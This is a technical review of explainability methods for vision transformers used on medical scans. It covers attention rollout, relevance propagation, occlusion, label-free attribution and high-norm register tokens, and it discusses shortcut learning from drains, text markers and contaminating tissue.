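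In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a DINO encoder they had fine-tuned on labeled blood cell and breast ultrasound images. The network uses a grid of 14 by 14 patches, so for an ultrasound image originally 500 pixels wide, each value in the map covers a square about 36 pixels wide before the map is enlarged.

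### Gradient attention rollout and Chefer's relevance method

Gradient attention rollout extends the last row of the table to all layers. For each layer it computes

*Ā* = *I* + (mean over heads of ∇*A* ⊙ *A*)⁺

where *A* holds a head's attention weights, ∇*A* holds the gradients of the score with respect to them, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, ⁺ sets negative values to zero and *I* stands for the residual path. It then multiplies the matrices across layers, as plain attention rollout does, and shows the class token's row as a map.

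The order of averaging across heads and removing negative values affects the map. If a patch has a product of 0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, averaging first gives 0, while removing negative values first gives 0.15. Software defaults also affect the map. The gradient rollout in Orobix's *vit explainability* package uses only four layers by default to save memory, although the documentation recommends using all of them. It also discards 90% of the elements by default.

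*LeGrad*, a newer method, uses the gradient itself as the signal and sums it over layers. This would correspond to the third row of the table in the three-patch example. The gradient shows how strongly the score would respond to more attention on a patch, and it can be large even if the patch currently gets little attention.

Chefer and colleagues replace the attention weight in the product with a relevance score. Their method has four steps:

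1. The program assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen diagnosis and 0 to all others.
2. It passes relevance backwards through the network, dividing it among each unit's inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0.
3. When it reaches an attention layer, it multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, keeps the positive values and averages the heads.
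4. It adds the identity matrix, multiplies the layers together as in rollout, and enlarges the class token's row to the size of the image.

Two parts of a transformer complicate the second step. At an attention layer, the simple rule would give the full relevance to both the weights and the value vectors, which doubles the total. At a residual connection that adds 101 and −100 to get 1, the rule assigns relevances of 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two relevances to about 0.5 each, so that the total stays at 1. This keeps the values small, but a path that lowered the result now has positive relevance.

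The method was developed on photographs, with a ViT trained on labels. Its maps separated objects from background with 79.7% of pixels correct when using all layers, 78.3% with the last layer alone, and 60.3% with a single layer near the input. The last layer therefore held most of the useful signal for outlining objects.

*Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses the same method to explain a ViT that classifies chest X-rays and was also not self-supervised. The study also shows how much a display choice can alter a map. For plain attention rollout, averaging the heads highlighted nearly the whole image, while taking the maximum and discarding the lowest 99% of values left a few small spots. Measured faithfulness was practically the same, at 0.11 and 0.10.

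### One map for each diagnosis

A map is class-specific if it changes with the diagnosis it is supposed to explain, and class-agnostic if it does not. Raw attention and plain rollout are class-agnostic by construction.

A map computed from a class score can still look nearly the same for every class. Chefer and colleagues observed this in several gradient and older relevance methods, and attributed it to the most prominent parts of the image dominating the maps. In a deletion test that measured the network's accuracy, one older relevance method scored 19.64 with maps of either the predicted or the true class, while their own method scored 17.03 with the predicted class and 16.04 with the true class. The two classes are the same whenever the network is right, so small changes are expected, but no change at all suggests that the map hardly depends on the class.

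*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that Chefer's method cleanly separates two animals in one photograph, while Grad-CAM and rollout do not. It bases this on pictures adapted from Chefer and colleagues' own paper. A developer can run the same check on an X-ray by generating maps for two unrelated findings. If the maps look alike, neither is good evidence about one particular finding.

Even a class-specific map shows only where a model responded. Barekatain and Glocker's fine-tuned DINO model classified a benign breast lesion as malignant with 79% confidence. The Grad-CAM map for "malignant" is bright over the centre of the lesion, and the map for "benign" is weaker. Barekatain and Glocker suggest that the model responded to features such as asymmetry or irregular margins, but the map is equally consistent with a response to the lesion's brightness or to a shadow across it.

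### Covering parts of the scan

Occlusion uses no gradients. The program covers one region *r*, often with a grey rectangle, runs the model again and records the change:

importance of *r* = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *r* covered)

The method works on any model, even one whose internals are inaccessible, but it takes many runs. Covering each patch of a RAD-DINO image in turn takes 1,369 runs. A larger rectangle needs fewer runs but gives a coarser map.

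Covering one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If a patient has fluid around both lungs and either side is enough for the diagnosis, covering one side leaves the score unchanged, so both sides look unimportant. RISE, a method described in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), covers many random combinations of regions and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that keep it visible. The model always makes the diagnosis when the left side is visible, but when the left side is hidden, it does so only in the half of cases where the right side is visible. The map therefore shows that the left side matters.

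The score also depends on what fills the covered region. RISE multiplies hidden pixels by zero, and a black patch over healthy lung may look like air and raise the pneumothorax score. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a score may drop only because the network wasn't trained on such images. An MAE may tolerate missing patches better because it was pretrained on images with patches removed, but it may lose some of this tolerance when fine-tuned on whole scans.

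### Explaining a vector

All these methods need a single number, but a self-supervised encoder without a head produces a vector. One way to get a map is to average the gradients of the vector's components, which *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) uses as a baseline. A region that raises one component and lowers another by the same amount then gets zero. The average also depends on the sign of each component, which is arbitrary because flipping it loses no information and a later head can flip it back.

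Crabbé and van der Schaar instead construct a number from the scan's own representation. They fix *f*(*x*), the encoder's output for the scan to be explained, and let a second image *x*′ vary:

*g*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*′)

This number is large when *x*′ produces a long vector pointing in the same direction as *f*(*x*). Any attribution method that works on a score also works on *g*, evaluated at *x*′ = *x*. If the method is linear in the output, the resulting map is the sum of the maps for all the components, each weighted by the component's value on this scan. Rotating or flipping the axes of the representation does not change the dot product, so the map stays the same.

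With a complete method such as integrated gradients, the attributions *b*ᵢ add up to the value of *g* at the scan minus its value at the baseline image *x̄*:

Σ *b*ᵢ = *g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̄*)

= *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x̄*)

= ‖*f*(*x*)‖² − *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x̄*)

So the map's values sum to the squared length of the representation minus a constant set by the baseline. Grad-CAM can also run on *g*, but it discards negative values, so its map doesn't sum to this total.

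Suppose an encoder turns an X-ray into two numbers, (4*m*, 1 + *e*). Here *m* is how much of a text marker is visible and *e* is how much of a collapsed lung's edge is visible, both between 0 and 1. The complete scan has the representation (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. For any partly visible version of it,

*g* = 4 × 4*m* + 2 × (1 + *e*) = 16*m* + 2*e* + 2

On a black image, *g* is 2. Integrated gradients assign 16 to the marker and 2 to the lung edge. These add up to 18, which is 20 − 2.

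Crabbé and van der Schaar tested such maps by covering the highest-ranked features and measuring how far the representation moved. On handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs, it moved significantly further than when they covered random features. This supports the maps as explanations of the representation, but the test did not involve a diagnosis. On the digits, they also compared encoders trained for different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts. The correlations between these encoders' maps were only 0.31 to 0.39, and their correlations with a classifier's maps were 0.32 to 0.44. An encoder's training task therefore affects which pixels shape its representation, so a map made for one encoder does not reliably show which pixels matter to another.

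### Random masks and chosen comparisons

RELAX applies the idea behind RISE to representations. It covers random parts of the scan and measures the cosine similarity between the original representation *h* and the masked one *h̄*, which compares their directions and disregards their lengths. The importance of a pixel is the average of

(*h* · *h̄* / ‖*h*‖‖*h̄*‖) × *M*ᵢ

over the masks, where *M*ᵢ is 1 if the pixel is visible, 0 if it is hidden and in between at the soft edges of a mask. Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their own formula gives about 0.03 for 3,000 masks and requires some 26,500 for 0.01, so small differences in a RELAX map may be noise.

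In the two-number example, there are four ways to hide or show the marker and the lung edge:

| Visible | Representation | Similarity to (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (4, 2) | 1.00 |
| Marker only | (4, 1) | 0.98 |
| Lung edge only | (0, 2) | 0.45 |
| Neither | (0, 1) | 0.45 |

The average similarity is 0.99 when the marker is visible and 0.72 when the lung edge is visible. The average over all four rows is also 0.72, so the lung edge barely affects this measure, even though 0.72 may seem high.

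RELAX also maps the variance of the similarities and presents it as uncertainty. In this example, the lung edge has a high variance because the similarity jumps between 0.45 and 1 depending on whether the marker is visible, so the "uncertainty" at the lung edge reflects the influence of another region.

RELAX and the dot product can assign different importance to the same region. If covering a region changes the representation from (4, 2) to (3, 4), the dot product with (4, 2) stays at 20, so occlusion applied to *g* gives the region no importance. The cosine similarity falls to 0.89, so RELAX gives it some. If the representation instead changes from (4, 2) to (2, 1), the dot product halves but the cosine similarity remains 1. Either change could affect a diagnosis. The plain gradient of the cosine similarity gives no information, because a scan's similarity to itself is at its maximum, where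 the gradient is zero.

Another question is what makes a scan resemble one group of images and differ from another. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, choose a set of images called the corpus and a comparison set called the foil, and explain

average similarity to the corpus − average similarity to the foil

again using cosine similarity. The corpus might contain a hundred X-rays with fractures, and the foil might be random X-rays. This brings labels back in, though only a few: the method could work well even with a single corpus image, and results were similar with 20 or more.

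Lin and colleagues tested the contrastive map on bone X-rays, using a network trained on labels to separate normal from abnormal. They took images from one class, used the other class as the corpus, and ran an insertion test on the probability of the corpus class. The score was 0.590 for the contrastive map, 0.406 for a random order and 0.330 for RELAX. RELAX did worse than the random order because it favors pixels that keep an image similar to itself, and in a normal X-ray those pixels are mostly poor evidence of abnormality.

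The meaning of a contrastive map depends on which images the user chooses. If most of the corpus X-rays carry the same text marker and the foil X-rays don't, the map may highlight the marker even though the user meant to ask about disease. Lin and colleagues also note that the method cannot explain similarity to a corpus that the encoder has learned nothing about.

### When the head uses something else

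Suppose a head on the two-number encoder uses only the second number as the pneumothorax score. The lung edge then adds 1 to the score and the marker adds nothing, even though it received 16 of the 18 units of label-free attribution. A developer might reject a sound diagnostic model because of the label-free map.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the encoder's representation were (4*e*, 1 + *m*), the label-free map would highlight the lung edge and look reassuring, while the same head would base the diagnosis entirely on the marker. A region can also move the representation strongly in a direction that lowers the score. Label-free maps do not reveal either problem because they leave out the head's weights.

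Once a linear head exists, the remedy is to explain its score, *w* · *f*(*x*′) + *b*, instead of *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*′). This takes no more computation and gives a separate map for each finding. Without a head, a contrastive map comes close. Lin and colleagues' derivation implies that it explains a linear score whose weights are the average direction of the corpus minus that of the foil, though a trained head will usually have different weights.

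Heads can differ in design as well as in weights. *Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies for left-ventricular segmentation* (2026) compared several ways of using frozen encoders to outline the heart's main pumping chamber and estimate how much blood it ejects. Simple hand-designed rules recovered much less of the information in the representations than small trained decoders did. An encoder's label-free map would be identical for all of these methods, because the encoder did not change.

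The missing head matters less in medical image retrieval. The system works with the representation directly, so explaining the representation is closer to explaining what the doctor receives. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies RELAX to an encoder that finds similar liver CT scans in an archive. RELAX still compares a scan with masked copies of itself, not with the scans the system returns. To explain why the system returned a particular scan, a developer could use that scan as the corpus in a contrastive map.

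## Bright spots made by the network itself

Attention maps from large transformers often contain a few isolated, very bright patches where the image shows almost nothing. On a chest X-ray, such a patch might lie in the black border beside the patient. The network usually produces these spots, rather than anything in the scan. By the later layers, the token at that position has lost most of the information about its own patch and instead holds information about the whole image, and the class token attends to it strongly.

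### The original account

LOST is a program that uses a frozen network's features to locate objects in photographs without labels. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why it worked worse with DINOv2 than with DINO, even though DINOv2 is the stronger successor. On one test collection, LOST scored 61.9% with DINO and 35.3% with DINOv2.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports that a few of DINOv2's patch tokens had a very high norm, which is the length of a token's vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of the tokens exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Of the six model sizes examined, only the three largest had them, and DINO had none.

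Three tests on photographs suggested what these high-norm tokens do. At the network's input, their patches were very similar to their four neighbours, so they added little information. Linear models trained to recover local information from single tokens did worse with high-norm tokens. They identified a patch's position in 22.8% of cases, against 41.7% with normal tokens, and reconstructed its pixels less accurately. The last test used one randomly chosen token to classify the whole image. On a collection of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with a normal token, 79.1% with a high-norm token and 87.3% with the class token. The gap between normal and high-norm tokens was much smaller on ImageNet, a large general collection (65.8% against 69.0%).

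Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. Their fix was to add extra tokens, called registers, to the sequence. Like the class token, a register doesn't correspond to any patch, but the network discards it after the last layer. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though they used four in most experiments. Adding registers raised LOST's score with DINOv2 to 55.4%.

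The high norms moved to the registers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) likewise describes registers as relocating the effect rather than eliminating it.

### Moving the spots without retraining

Adding registers in this way means training the network again from the start. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add one to a finished network. They traced the high norms to a small number of neurons in the networks that process each token separately after attention. Their method has four steps:

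1. Run a set of images through the network and mark the patches whose norm exceeds a threshold.
2. In the layers up to the point where the high norms emerge, find the neurons with the highest average activity at the marked patches. The researchers kept 10 neurons in OpenCLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, and 45 in the large DINOv2.
3. Add one token filled with zeros to the input.
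4. As the network processes a new image, copy each selected neuron's highest activity into the extra token and set that neuron to zero everywhere else.

The high norm and the attention then move to the extra token. With the large DINOv2, LOST's score rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. Classification accuracy stayed at 86.3%. Applying the same procedure to randomly chosen neurons did not move the spots.

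Setting the selected neurons to zero without providing an extra token lowered OpenCLIP's classification performance by about 20%, so the network needs the high-norm activity somewhere, even if its location has little to do with the image. This is stronger evidence than the linear models provide, since a linear model can extract information that the network never uses.

CLIP, a model similar to OpenCLIP, can misclassify a photographed object that has the name of a different object written on it. When Jiang, Dravid and colleagues moved the high norms onto the writing, the success rate of such attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when the writing was painted over. A patch that becomes a store therefore loses much of its own content. In a scan, the model could lose a small lesion this way, although a store is unlikely to form on a lesion that differs from its surroundings.

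### The 2026 reassessment

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original tests on more networks, again with photographs. The networks included Swin and PVT, whose grids become coarser from one stage to the next.

| Claim from 2023 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | True of the giant DINOv2, but the large one had bright spots without high output norms |
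| High-norm tokens emerge in large models | Some small models have them too, including the base OpenCLIP |
| They appear where patches resemble their neighbours | True of three ordinary ViTs, only slightly true of Swin and not true of PVT |
| They hold little local and much global information | Largely true of the same three ViTs, but not of Swin or PVT |
| Registers remove the spots without harming performance | True of DINOv2, the only model tested with registers |

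The exception to the first claim may depend on the researchers' choice to measure norms at the output of the last layer. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found that in the large DINOv2 the highest norms drop sharply in that layer, so they looked for high-norm tokens one layer earlier. The last layer's attention also acts on the tokens that enter it, so a patch could have a high norm when it attracts attention and a normal one at the output. Measuring the norm just before the layer whose attention the map shows would be a better test of whether a bright spot is a high-norm token.

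Before the reassessment, Darcet and colleagues had seen high-norm tokens in base-sized OpenCLIP and in DeiT III, a ViT trained with labels. The reassessment strengthens the case that model size alone does not determine whether these tokens emerge. The base OpenCLIP had higher norms than a much larger version, while the small and base DINOv2 had no clear outliers. The visible effect on the maps also varies. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), DINOv2's example map has a single suspicious patch, whereas the maps of DeiT III and CLIP are much more affected.

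Some of the differences may come from how outliers were defined. Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the tokens with the top 2% of norms in every model as outliers, so even a model with no unusual tokens would have some outliers. In PVT, a linear model identified the position of these outliers with 100% accuracy. This would happen if the same position had the highest norm in every image, even if the tokens don't specialise in storing positions.

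The reassessment left the cause open, but Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) have since identified part of it in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*. In the large DINOv2, they tracked background patches that ended up receiving more of the class token's attention than any patch showing an object. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches attended unusually strongly to the class token. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to attend strongly to them around layers 18 to 20.

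To test whether the first step causes the others, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention any patch could give to the class token. As they tightened the limit, the average norm of the affected patches fell steadily from 523, reaching 124 when they blocked this attention completely. The share of the class token's attention that went to these patches fell from 29% to 12%. Attention to the class token is therefore a major cause, but probably not the only one, because a norm of 124 is still about two and a half times that of ordinary background.

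### Where the spots could appear in scans

Scans contain many patches that resemble their neighbours, such as the black border of an X-ray, the air around a patient in a CT slice and the blank glass of a pathology slide. In photographs, high-norm tokens gather near the edges, which Darcet and colleagues attribute to people placing their subject in the centre. Scans usually centre the body too. If the 2.37% rate found in the giant DINOv2 model held for a grid of 37 by 37 patches, about 32 of the 1,369 patches would have high-norm tokens.

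The spots could also appear on uniform anatomy. A large collection of fluid around a lung is almost evenly white on an X-ray. A high-norm token could appear there because the area is uniform, and make it look as though the model had located the fluid.

Several medical encoders use DINOv2 or a close relative:

| Encoder | Images | Size | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadioDINO-s16 | Radiology images | Small | None |
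| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | Base | None |
| 3DINO | CT, MRI and PET volumes | Large | None described |
| UNI2-h | Pathology slides | Huge | Eight |
| Atlas2 | Pathology slides | About 2 billion parameters | Yes |

RAD-DINO is probably at fairly low risk of high-norm tokens. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) confirms that it is a base-sized model, and the base DINOv2 showed no such tokens on photographs, though RAD-DINO's further training on X-rays might have changed this. The risk seems higher for 3DINO. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) describes it as a large ViT trained on about 100,000 volumes with a mixture of whole-image and masked-patch objectives, and the tokens emerged in DINOv2 at the large size.

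Developers also apply general-purpose encoders directly to scans. *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) uses patch features from the large DINOv2 model on brain MRI and lung CT. A high-norm token would describe its own location poorly, so it could affect the anomaly detection as well as the explanation. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tests DINOv3 on chest X-rays, pathology images, CT and MRI. High-norm background patches also emerged during training of a 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports that registers suppressed them better than a change to the attention mechanism did.

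In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) give UNI2-h and three versions of Atlas2 square pieces of slides containing at least 50% artefact-free tissue. Up to half of a piece can therefore be blank, and bright spots could form there if the registers do not absorb them. The aggregator that produces a whole-slide heatmap, however, scores each piece separately, so a blank piece cannot collect information from the rest of the slide as a patch inside the encoder can from the rest of its piece.

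A brief search found no count of high-norm patches on medical scans. The closest measurement is in *M3-Score* (2026), which reports that vectors inside RadioDINO typically have norms of 100 to 300, depending on the layer. This range does not separate unusual patches from ordinary tokens, so it does not establish that the model stores information in background patches. It does suggest that Darcet and colleagues' cutoff of 150 would be a poor choice for RadioDINO. The cutoff has to be based on the distribution of norms in the model and layer under study.

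### Telling a store from reliance on the background

A bright patch in the corner of an X-ray could be where the network stores information, or it could contain something the model uses, such as a text marker. Attention alone cannot fully distinguish the two. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, which studies annotations in X-ray corners, looks for heads that concentrate on a single patch and attend more than twice as much to the top-left corner as to the lungs. A high-norm token in the black area around a marker could produce the same pattern.

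The way to separate them is to treat the patch's pixels and its token as different things. A developer can change the pixels in the scan, for example by replacing the corner with the same corner from another patient's film. Separately, the developer can leave the scan as it is and set the class token's attention to that patch to zero inside the network. The likely results are:

| What the bright patch holds | Diagnosis after changing the pixels | Diagnosis after removing the attention |
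|---|---|---|
| A local feature that the model uses | Changes | May change |
| Stored information about the whole image | Hardly changes | May change |
| A value vector close to zero | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

The last row covers patches that receive a large weight but contribute little. Darcet and colleagues saw signs of this in OpenCLIP, where the spots were visible in the queries and keys but not in the values. Here the developer should not rescale the remaining weights after removing one. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch with an empty vector and 0.1 to a patch that would add 2 to the score at a weight of 1. The head adds 0.2. If the developer removes the first weight and rescales the second to 1, the head adds 2, and the empty patch wrongly appears to matter a lot.

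Changing the pixels is also complicated, because the network may move the information it stored there to another uniform patch. The result to look at is therefore whether the diagnosis changes, rather than whether the bright spot disappears.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, ran a similar test on a ViT trained with labels to classify photographs. They ranked patches by how closely each patch's token matched the class token, and most of the highest-ranked patches were background. When they covered up to 70% of a photograph's patches, starting with the highest-ranked, accuracy did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. Accuracy fell sharply when they started with the lowest-ranked patches instead.

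The result supports the conclusion that the background tokens held information about the object, but that the classification did not depend on what the background showed. This is narrower than Shi and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the network relies on the background as a shortcut. A doctor worried about a hospital's text marker needs this distinction to tell whether the model is unsafe or only its map is misleading.

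### Why a cleaner map can still mislead

Registers remove bright spots from the patches, but they can also supply much of the information in the image's summary. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined four sizes of DINOv2 with registers on photographs. In the small and base models, the last layer's class token attended mainly to patches. In the large and giant models, it attended more to the registers, which an attention map normally leaves out.

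Lappe and Giese then computed the last attention layer's output using only the patches or only the registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the relationships between images almost perfectly. In the giant model, the registers alone reproduced them better than the patches did. For one photograph with a clean-looking map, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the layer's full output, so the two were practically unrelated. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this large for all images.

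A map that leaves out the registers could hide a shortcut in a medical model. Suppose the registers pick up a text marker in an early layer and pass that information to the class token in the last layer. If the class token gives 80% of its attention to the registers and 20% to the patches, the map shows only the 20%, rescaled to full brightness. It could highlight the lungs even though the diagnosis depended on the marker.

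Other results also show that a cleaner map does not always locate the object better. Shi and colleagues measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay on the object. For a ViT trained with labels, registers removed the high norms, but the rate fell from 42.7% to 41.5%. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues compared DINOv2's attention maps with object outlines. Training with registers raised the share of correct pixels from 87.6% to 91.4% but lowered the overlap score from 38.3 to 33.9. Using their own untrained register instead left pixel accuracy at 87.6% and raised the overlap score only from 38.3 to 38.9.

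None of these comparisons involves a diagnosis. For a medical model with registers, a developer could report the share of the class token's attention that goes to the registers, then remove the registers' contribution and record how much each diagnostic score changes. If the scores change a lot, even a clean-looking map of the patches leaves out much of what the diagnosis depends on.

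## Text markers, drains and other artefacts in the image

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by draining the air through a tube in the chest, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. Public collections contain many X-rays taken after this treatment, so the tube predicts pneumothorax well. Because training only rewards a network for reducing its errors, the network can learn to rely on the tube instead of the edge of the lung. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) point out that a model that learns this shortcut is less accurate for patients who have not yet been treated. These patients most need the diagnosis. ECG cables can become a similar shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air.

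Pretraining without labels does not prevent shortcuts, because a head trained on labels can still learn them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, froze the self-supervised RAD-DINO encoder and trained a linear head on 1,152 chest X-rays. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. The head's accuracy in its worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% in the worst group for a head trained on balanced data. The groups are small, and 56.0% is little better than guessing, but accuracy well below 50% is what one would expect from a head that detects drains.

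### Hospital markings and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such convolutional networks and trained them with labels. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

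The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. Other maps highlighted arrows, image edges and the shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues tested these suspicions by editing the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative X-ray and fell for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the odds, so the networks were also using the patient's position.

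Testing at a new hospital would not catch every shortcut of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in other collections. If either is linked to the disease at both the original hospital and the new one, a model that relies on it will still look accurate.

### Three explanations for a bright artefact

The swapping experiment was necessary because a highlighted marker can mean three different things:

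- The model relies on the marker, so changing it changes the diagnosis.
- The model attends to the marker without using it, as can happen with a high-norm token or a value vector close to zero.
- The map is wrong, for example because the method highlights sharp edges whatever the model does with them.

Only reliance makes the current model unsafe, though a new head on the same encoder could still come to use the marker.

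### An attention head that looks at the corner

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi describe a case where these explanations are hard to tell apart. They examined all 144 attention heads of a standard ViT trained on ImageNet photographs. The model was neither medical nor self-supervised. On an X-ray with the text "D CLINO" in the top-left corner, one head in layer 8 gave 34.6% of the class token's attention to a single patch in that corner. No other head gave more than 12.4% to any one patch.

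They then ran the model on 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. For each one, they divided the head's average attention to nine patches in the top-left corner by its average attention to 36 patches in the centre, which stood in for the lungs. They counted an X-ray as affected if this ratio was above 2, and 123 (62%) were. The ratio averaged 57.5 in the affected X-rays and 0.77 in the others. In a second collection, 79% of X-rays were affected, and two other ViTs had similar heads.

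The ratio overstates how much the head concentrates on the corner patches. In affected X-rays, each of the nine corner patches received 1.64% of the attention on average, or about 15% in total, compared with 4.6% if attention had been spread evenly. The ratio is so large partly because the head gave the central patches very little attention.

To find out what attracted the attention, Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled in the corner with texture that continued the surrounding image. In affected X-rays, attention to the lungs rose to 1.52 times its original level on average, while in the others it hardly changed (0.99 times). The pixels in the corner therefore influence this head, but it may respond to any strong contrast there rather than to text in particular. Affected X-rays had more contrast in the corner, and covering the corner with a sharp-edged, flat grey square, which contains no text, increased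 the head's attention to it.

Next, they fine-tuned the whole network on X-rays, and 121 of the 123 affected images (98.4%) stayed affected. They argue that training wouldn't suppress the head because the text predicts the diagnosis in the training data. But training wouldn't suppress the head either if the diagnosis didn't depend on it. They used only 200 images and a low learning rate, so the weights may not have changed much.

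In the most informative experiment, Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed the head from a different ViT, which someone else had already fine-tuned to recognise chest conditions. This changed the predicted label in 4.9% of affected X-rays and 5.2% of the others (*p* = 0.340). A second classifier gave a similar result. Removing three heads at once changed the label in 9.8% of affected X-rays and 11.7% of the others (*p* = 0.532).

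Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the text redundantly, so other parts make up for the missing head. The rival explanation is that the classifier doesn't use this head to read the text for its diagnosis. Under either explanation, removing the head would affect the marked X-rays no more than the rest. They reject the rival explanation because they had shown that the corner drives the head's attention, but that doesn't establish whether the classifier uses the head's output.

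The three-head experiment adds little. The other two heads were chosen for their concentrated attention, but neither put more than about 9% of it on any one patch, and the paper does not show that they attend to corner text. The samples are also small. After removing one head, the difference between the groups has a rough 95% interval of −7 to +6 percentage points, estimated from the changed labels, so a moderate effect could have been missed.

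The filled-in X-rays could have helped settle the question, because removing the text from the image also removes every redundant copy of it inside the network. If the classifier relies on the text, filling in the corner should change its diagnoses more in affected X-rays than in others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report how filling in the corner changed the attention, but not how it changed any diagnosis. Their claim that behavioural testing cannot find such a mechanism is too strong, because DeGrave and colleagues used a test of this kind to find reliance on markers.

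### Tissue from another patient

One pathology study measured both the attention that models gave to an artefact and the artefact's effect on the diagnosis. Slides sometimes carry a fragment of someone else's tissue, left by an unclean tool or water bath. In *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that this happens in up to 3% of slides. They trained four models, three for the placenta and one for prostate cancer. Each used a frozen encoder followed by an aggregator that weights the patches by attention. The encoders were trained on ImageNet photographs, so they were not self-supervised medical encoders.

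They then added patches of foreign tissue to the slides without removing any of the patient's own. A foreign patch often received at least as much attention as a patch of the patient's tissue. Adding one prostate patch for every hundred placenta patches lowered the balanced accuracy for a disease of the placental blood vessels from 0.74 to 0.69. In the prostate model, adding highly attended bladder patches that covered only 0.033 mm² produced a false-positive rate of 97%.

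However, high attention did not always cause errors. Umbilical cord was among the tissues that the model for estimating the age of a pregnancy attended to most, but it did not disturb the estimates. The arithmetic of attention explains how this can happen. Suppose that foreign patches take a share *α* of the attention, and that a linear head would give the score *s*ₚ for the patient's tissue alone and *s*𝒸 for the foreign tissue alone. The slide's score is then

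*s* = (1 − *α*)*s*ₚ + *αs*𝒸

With *α* = 0.2 and a correct estimate of 38 weeks, foreign tissue that scores 26 weeks lowers the result to 35.6. Foreign tissue that scores 38 leaves the result unchanged, although both are equally bright on the attention map. The real models had non-linear heads, but the same principle applies.

The models made errors because they had never seen bladder tissue in a prostate biopsy. This kind of contamination is not a shortcut, since the models could not have learned that bladder tissue predicts cancer. An artefact can therefore affect a diagnosis even if the training data contain no misleading correlation, and searching for such correlations will not reveal the problem.

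### Encoders that carry the hospital's signature

A hospital's scanner, settings and image processing can leave traces in a scan even when nothing is printed on it. Self-supervised encoders preserve many of these traces. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested a frozen encoder pretrained without labels on about 41,000 brain MRI scans. A simple classifier used the encoder's output to predict which of six sites had scanned a person, and scored 0.948, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for age, sex and autism diagnosis did not exceed 0.41 at any depth of the network.

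The signature was already in the scans and did not depend on pretraining. An untrained copy of the network with random weights scored 0.956, and the raw scan, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 voxels and given to no network, scored 0.95. Differences in age, sex and diagnosis among the people scanned did not account for the signature either, since adjusting for these left at least 95% of the site score.

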